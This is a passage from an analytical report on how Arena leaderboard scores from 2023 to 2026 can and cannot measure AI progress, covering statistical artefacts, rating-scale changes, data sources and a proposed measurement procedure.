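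Arena's listing rules can make the frontier step down as well as up. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets a company list a model at launch if people can already use it in Arena's direct chat and the company promises a full public release within two weeks. If the company misses that deadline, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena also removes a new model that stays publicly available for less than 30 days. If Arena removed a leader that was 8 points ahead of the second model, the frontier would fall by 8 points, then rise by 8 when the leader returned. A detector with a low enough threshold would report two jumps even though the model hadn't changed.

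### Steps from the scale and the records

A change in the scale's zero point appears in the frontier series as a permanent step. A few frozen models plotted alongside it would show the same step on the same day.

Many changes in the counting rules stretch the scale instead. Suppose a new way of handling ties widens every gap by 5%, and the anchor model stays at LMArena's 1,114 points. A model at 1,200, which is 86 points above the anchor, gains 4 points, while a model at 1,500, which is 386 points above, gains 19. The frontier series therefore moves more than almost any other model's score, and the same 5% would produce a larger step each year as the leaders move further from the anchor. An analyst can detect a stretch by plotting each model's change against its old score, since a stretch produces a sloping line and a shift produces a flat one.

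How often the analyst samples the board also affects whether a scale change looks like a jump. Suppose a change like Arena's gradual addition of older chat votes in May 2026 raised the leader's score by 10 points in four equal weekly steps. Monthly data would show one jump of 10 points, while weekly data would show four changes of 2.5 points, which a 10-point threshold would miss.

The records contain breaks. On 5 August 2025 Arena began to include battles against unlisted models in its vote totals. The scores didn't change, but an analyst who estimates standard errors from the vote totals would see them shrink that day even with no new votes. The reweighting of July 2025 had already widened the published intervals, so an analyst who divides score changes by the interval widths needs to treat the periods before and after it separately.

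Changes to a model's name or host can also create a step that has nothing to do with a new model. In December 2025, Arena renamed the text model grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat, which looks like one model leaving and another arriving in a table sorted by name. In March 2026, an older version of xAI's image model received a dated name on the image-editing board, and the undated name passed to the latest version. A plot that follows the undated name therefore joins two different models. In August 2026, Arena changed the scores of two image models to reflect the makers' own servers rather than an outside host's. Arena's changelog is the quickest place to find such changes.

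The effect sizes in the table come from the worked examples, so they show roughly how large each effect is under the stated conditions, not its average size on Arena.

| Effect | Sign | Size in points | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, each date fitted separately | Either; tends to reverse at the next date | 7.1 per change with a standard error of 5 | Neighbouring changes have a correlation near −0.5; yearly volatility rises with denser dates |
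| Random error, accumulating votes | Either; no tendency to reverse from week to week | 1.4 a week at 4,800 votes, 0.3 at 25,200 | Compare each change with √(s₁² − s₂²) |
| Unequal vote counts | Either; false jumps | Standard deviations of 3 and 15 give a kurtosis of 5.6 | Divide each change by its own standard error |
| Highest of several near-tied scores | Up, then down | 4.6 for ten tied models with a standard error of 3 | Count the models with a best rank of 1; check the leader's score later |
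| Best-of-N selection | Up at release, then fades | 12.7 for 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each | Average the scores of all new models by weeks since release |
| Style | Up if answers become longer or more formatted; lasting | 22 for half a standard deviation of length | Compare the plain and style-controlled histories |
| Shift of the scale | Either; lasting | The same for every model | Frozen models move by the same amount on the same day |
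| Stretch of the scale | Up for models above the anchor if gaps widen, down if they narrow | 19 at a score of 1,500 for a 5% stretch | Plot each model's change against its old score |
| Removal or renaming of a model | Either | The gap between the old and new top scores | Check the changelog and the model's identity |

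## What Arena's history from 2023 to 2026 can support

An analyst looking for these effects in Arena's history needs a record of the leaderboard on each date and, if possible, the votes that produced it. Both kinds of record exist, but they cover different periods.

### The available records

In 2026 Arena released the full history of its published leaderboards as a dataset on Hugging Face. Its 14 parts cover Arena's ten boards and the style-controlled versions of the text, vision, search and document boards. Each part comes in a "latest" version with only the newest table and a "full" version with every table. Every row has its publication date, so the full version shows the scores readers saw at the time.

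Outside archives are a useful check on Arena's dataset, which Arena maintains itself and has had to repair by hand at least once. *I Built an Auto-Updating Archive of Every AI Arena Leaderboard* (Wu Long) describes a program that copies all ten boards every day, with scores, intervals and vote counts. *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores* (mathewhe, 2025) contains date-tagged copies of the text board.

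News reports are less reliable. IT之家 (2026) printed a table for 12–18 October with the same scores and vote counts for text, coding and web development as its table of 12 October. The text board was gaining about 100,000 votes a week at the time, so the second table can't be new data. The 2026 examples in this section come from similar tables reprinted in the press, and anyone who builds on them should first check the dates and scores against Arena's full dataset.

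Raw votes are scarcer. Arena published a set of conversations in 2023, with a notebook for recalculating the ratings, and by April 2025 it had released 1.5 million user prompts for research (Arena, 2025). But the 1.8 million votes that Chen et al. and Bakshi et al. analysed end in August 2024, and later releases are much smaller. Outsiders can therefore refit ratings for the first 16 months with one method, but must study 2026 mostly through published scores.

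### First-published and refitted scores

An analyst can draw a frontier series from these records either by taking the top score from each old table or by plotting every model in one recent table at its release date.

The first-published series includes every change of scale and every debut score that was high by chance. The refitted series puts all models on one scale and gives early luck time to average out. It can't fall, because it includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model in the final table.

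The choice of date changes the size of the gaps between individual models. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 on the text board by 4 points on 21 August 2026 and by 1 point on 22 November.

Mixing the two kinds of score can cause larger errors. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1,000 in Chen and colleagues' fit, where it is the anchor model, and 1,152 in LMSYS's fit of December 2023. Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives GPT-4 "more than 1,300 Arena points" in May 2023. A series that starts there and ends at the leader's 1,503 in March 2026 rises by about 200 points. In Arena's dataset, the average of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 over almost the same period. Part of the difference is that the first series follows the leader and the second averages five models, but the GPT-4 figure probably also comes from a later fit.

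*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) avoids this problem by taking all its scores from one table, dated 4 August 2025. It plots 23 open and 24 closed models at their announcement dates, where scores are available, and draws a separate frontier for each group. This works well for comparing the two groups' progress, but less well for explaining how markets reacted to a release, because investors saw that week's scores, not those from August 2025.

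### Trends and gaps that others have measured

The AI Index uses Arena scores to compare countries. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with a score of 1,503, according to The Next Web (2026), and the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The AI Index reports this gap as 2.7%.

The 39-point difference implies that voters should prefer the American model 56% of the time. The percentage gap is not meaningful, because it depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. Adding 500 points to every score would make it 2.0%. The same objection applies to the gap between closed and open-weight models, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

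The gap also depends on the board. On 22 November 2026, the best Chinese model was again 39 points behind the leader on the text board. On the web development board, the gap had grown from 17 points in August to 73.

*What is LMArena actually measuring*, a forum post, discusses a forecasting paper that found Arena scores rose linearly with release date and with the logarithm of training compute. These trends consistently underestimated models released in mid-2025. Either faster progress or a change in the scale, such as the text board's probable switch to style control around the same time, would explain this. A forecaster can separate the two explanations by refitting the trends to old models' scores from the newer table.

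The investor Tunguz grouped models by size and reported that the smallest had raised their win rates by 32% in four months, compared with 22% to 30% for larger classes. He saw steady progress in three classes and signs of an inflection among the largest models. His table gives one percentage for each class, without uncertainty intervals. An inflection at the end of a series depends on the newest models, which usually have the fewest votes.

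mayerwin (2026), in *Arena AI Model ELO History*, plotted every model's score over time, and readers argued about why old models slowly lose points. One blamed stronger newcomers, while another replied that newcomers matter only if the anchor changes. The evidence from the text board favours the second reader. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and 1,503 on 22 November, although six models had passed it.

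### Six score changes from autumn 2026

The table compares each change with √(s₁² − s₂²), the typical change due to random error for a model that keeps its old votes. The standard errors s₁ and s₂ come from the intervals in three of the weekly tables.

| Model and board | Dates | Score | Votes | Typical change from random error | Actual change ÷ typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, text | 12 Oct – 22 Nov | 1,525 → 1,520 | 4,892 → 27,193 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
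| Claude Opus 5.5 Max, web development | 12 Oct – 22 Nov | 1,813 → 1,819 | 2,294 → 4,952 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, web development | 15 Nov – 22 Nov | 1,838 → 1,824 | 1,215 → 2,042 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Flux 3 Video, text-to-video | 15 Nov – 22 Nov | 1,491 → 1,458 | 1,314 → 30,913 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini Nano Banana 2.1, text-to-image | 15 Nov – 22 Nov | 1,327 → 1,305 | 4,961 → 45,471 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
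| GPT-6 Astra, web development | 12 Oct – 15 Nov | 1,786 → 1,764 | 5,189 → 8,470 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The published intervals are rounded to whole points, so the ratios are approximate, but rounding can't bring any of the last three below 4.

Argon's decline from 1,525 to 1,522 and then 1,520 is ordinary random error. It is also weak evidence on whether Google had picked Argon from many private variants. If Argon had been the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants, and all 4,892 early votes had counted in the choice, its score should have fallen by about 8 points. The actual fall of 5 points is about equally compatible with an expected fall of 8 and with an expected fall of zero.

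Claude Fable 5.2 is a borderline case. An unchanged model's score moves by at least two standard errors in about one comparison in 20, so this should happen to at least one of ten leading models about 40% of the time. New leaders are also more likely to fall than to rise. When Fable 5.2 first appeared, it led Claude Opus 5.5 Max by 23 points, with a margin of error of 24 points. IT之家 (2026) called this a clear advantage. A week later the lead was 5 points. The second week's votes alone imply a score of about 1,803 for Fable 5.2, below Opus 5.5 Max.

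Random error can't explain why the scores of the two media models fell. Neither model gained votes between mid-October and mid-November. Then, within a week, Flux 3 Video gained nearly 30,000 and Nano Banana about 40,000. With the new votes, Flux's score fell about 35 points below its early level, and Nano Banana's fell about 25 points below.

The two image models that fell in November may have done so because their first scores came from only some of Arena's users. This must have happened with another image model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, because when Arena updated its score in May 2026, it wrote in the changelog that the new score reflected "performance across Arena's full user base". Whatever caused the November declines, IT之家 (2026) presented them as the week's biggest, which could suggest to readers that the models had become worse.

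The text board's leader may be open to the same kind of revision. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes on 15 November and 4,262 a week later, while Argon gained more than 6,000. Any luck in Carbon's score can't average out until it receives new votes. The slight drop in its total also shows that Arena removes some votes after counting them.

GPT-6 Astra's fall is harder to explain. The votes it received between the two dates imply a score of about 1,729, which is 57 points below its earlier score. Anthropic's leading models moved by only 2 points on the same board, so a change in the scale is unlikely. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model, or Arena may have changed which of the model's votes it counts. The published scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

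### A rise of 122 points on the web development board

The web development board shows a movement too large to be an artefact of the scale. Claude Opus 5 Max led it on 21 August 2026 with 1,691 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 Max led on 12 October with 1,813. Three leading models from August were still on the October board:

- Claude Opus 5 Max scored 1,691 both times.
- Kimi K3 Max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 1,674 to 1,654.
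- Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 1,669 to 1,672.

These models lost about 6 points on average, so a general rise in the scale doesn't explain the new leader's score. The best control is Opus 5 Max, which had 17,320 votes by October. Qwen 3.8 Max is a weaker control because its total of about 3,400 votes slowly shrank during the autumn, which suggests that it was no longer appearing in new battles, like a retired model.

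In the October table, Opus 5.5 Max led Opus 5 Max by 122 ±16 points, which corresponds to an expected 67% of the votes between them. Picking the top scorer from 27 identical variants would add about 15 points by luck, and that gain should have shrunk as the new model's votes more than doubled. Instead, its score had risen by 6 points by late November, so selection was probably not a large part of its lead.

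This still doesn't show that the new model writes better code. Arena's dataset has no style-controlled version of the web development board, so nobody can tell from the published scores how many of the 122 points came from better-looking pages.

### The text board and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The text board moved much less. On 22 November 2026 its leader was 24 ±10 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed in February, and should get 53% of the votes against it. That lead amounts to a gain of about 30 points a year, compared with an average of about 170 a year for the top five models since 2023.

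The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such slowdown. According to Epoch AI, which compiles the index, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Between February and September 2026, the frontier rose from 155.6 to 167, a rate of nearly 20 points a year.

Points on the two scales are not comparable, but their margins of error can be converted to months of progress. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Half the width of that interval is about 1.4 points, or five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Carbon's 95% interval of ±10 points equals four months of progress at the text board's recent pace, so the board can't show in which quarter of 2026 most of the progress came.

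The frontier on web development rose by 133 points in the three months to 22 November. At that pace, the leader's interval of ±16 points equals only 11 days of progress. A noisier board can therefore give a better record of progress if its models differ more.

### Whether votes flatten when both answers are good

One explanation for the slow progress on the text board is that most prompts are now too easy to reveal improvements. If both answers satisfy the user, the vote depends on taste or chance. Suppose the newest model wins 60% of battles against an older model on the hardest third of prompts and splits the rest evenly. It then wins 53.3% overall and leads by 23 points, compared with 70 points on the hard prompts alone.

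The October boards fit this explanation. The top ten models were within 31 points of each other on text and 22 points on the text board's coding category, but 139 points apart on web development. Web development voters can try a working page, while voters in the coding category judge a chat answer they may never run. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on web development, ninth on coding and outside the top ten on text. But web development voters may also reward visual design, so the wider gaps may not come only from differences in difficulty.

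Votes from 2023–24 give less support to the idea. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles ended about where it began, whereas it should have fallen if better models had left users satisfied. Their data end in August 2024, and users' standards may since have risen more slowly than model quality.

A rise in ties would be another sign that users see little difference between models. In late 2026 about 23% of the leader's battles had no winner, compared with 35% of battles between unrelated models in the older data. But the newer figure includes votes from ordinary chats, which always have a winner, and covers one strong model rather than the whole board. The comparison therefore shows no sign of saturation but can't rule it out.

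Arena responded to easy prompts in November 2025 by introducing Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only prompts requiring deep reasoning and specific knowledge. These make up 5.5% of all prompts, while an earlier selection, Arena Hard, included about a third. Arena reports that the expert prompts separate models more sharply.

The main board might not show that difference, because a model that won every battle on expert prompts and half of the others would win 52.75% overall and gain only 19 points.

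A new model with 5,000 votes would have only about 275 on expert prompts, which makes its interval about 4.3 times as wide, or about ±41 points. The expert ranking therefore separates two models more clearly than the main board only if the gap between them is more than 4.3 times as large on expert prompts. A 24-point lead on the text board would have to grow to more than about 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

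Harder prompts also don't guarantee a broader test. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a sequence of models, each optimised to raise its Elo rating on prompts that require different mixtures of skills. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialised in the skills most common in the original prompts. Adding prompts that sharply separated the models made this specialisation worse.

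Arena Expert selects prompts for difficulty, not for how well they separate models, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The result would become relevant if most expert prompts came from a few fields. You can't detect this kind of specialisation from a score history, because a model can gain as many points by improving greatly at one common task as by improving a little at everything.

### How often jumps occur

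Arena's history is about 3.5 years long, too short to measure the frequency of rare jumps well. If jumps occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in 3.5 years is e^(−3.5λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3.0/3.5, or about 0.86. A history with no jumps is therefore still compatible with an average of one every 14 months.

The same assumption, known as a Poisson process, gives a range for other counts:

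| Jumps in 3.5 years | Average per year | 95% range for the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.4 to 5.3 |

The upper limit in the first row is one-sided, because the rate can't be below zero.

With five jumps, the highest plausible rate is seven times the lowest. Five jumps are also too few to show that jumps are becoming more frequent. Even at a constant rate, at least four of the five would fall in the same half of the period 37.5% of the time.

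These ranges also treat the number of jumps as known, but it depends on the threshold, the board and the date of the scores. Between 21 August and 12 October 2026 the web development board had three new leaders. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, GPT-6 Astra on 5 September and Claude Opus 5.5 Max on 23 September. The three steps were 53, 42 and 27 points on the October scores. On the 15 November scores they were 51, 22 and 51, assuming that Opus 5 Max stayed at 1,691. GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen, which made the second step smaller and the third larger. The text board had one new leader, Argon, whose step was 21 points on the October scores and 18 on the November ones.

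| Threshold for a jump | Web development, October scores | Web development, November scores | Text, October scores | Text, November scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 points | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 points | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 points | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who saw only the August and October tables would instead record one jump of 122 points. Three jumps in 52 days is a rate of 21 a year, but the window starts just before a cluster of releases.

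The histories of the ten boards aren't independent, because a single strong release can cause a jump on several boards. In the week of 16–22 November, new models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared on several boards almost at once. Counting such jumps separately would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is.

### A procedure for measuring progress

An organisation with access to Arena's votes could estimate progress in a way that deals with most of these problems:

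1. Set the jump threshold and the length of each period before looking at the scores.
2. Apply the same rules to all votes, old and new. This covers ties, repeated prompts, votes from ordinary chats and the model that sorts prompts into categories.
3. Discard votes from before a model's public release, and wait for at least 3,000 new ones before including it.
4. Fit each quarter's votes separately, and set the average score of about ten frozen reference models to the same value every time.
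5. Do this once with style control and once without it.
6. Draw a random sample of users with replacement, keep all the votes of each selected user, and repeat the fits. Do this 1,000 times, choosing the leader and counting the jumps afresh each time.

Resampling users rather than single votes in the last step accounts for each person's tastes. Choosing the leader again in every sample makes the frontier series and the jump count reflect the uncertainty about which model is first. If the top score averages 3 points higher in the resampled data than in the original data, the original top score is probably about 3 points too high.

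Waiting for new votes takes little time for a popular model. Argon gained about 540 a day between 12 October and 22 November, so it would have reached 3,000 in less than six days. A model like Carbon, which gained none in a week, would be left out of the series.

Outsiders can do only part of this for 2026. They can compare a new leader with the previous one in the same table, preferably several weeks after release. On 22 November, Carbon was 23 ±11 points above Claude Fable 5, the August leader, so the text frontier had probably risen by 12 to 34 points. The leader's scores as first published, 1,508 and 1,527, give a rise of 19 points but no error range. The chance that Carbon was really ahead of Argon was about 89%, if the published intervals account for all the error.

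Running the procedure on the full votes would show how often Arena's users prefer each quarter's best model to earlier ones, with a range for every step, and how much of each step came with a change in length or formatting. Dropping the early votes would remove most of the luck from private testing, but not the advantage of a company that tested 27 candidates over one that tested a single model.

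Even a complete record of Arena's votes would leave some gaps. Nobody can find out how a model that has been shut down would have answered today's prompts. If a company quietly changes a model but keeps its name, the votes may show that its score moved, as GPT-6 Astra's did, but not what the company changed. The votes also don't measure abilities that Arena's users never test, such as carrying out a research project over several weeks.
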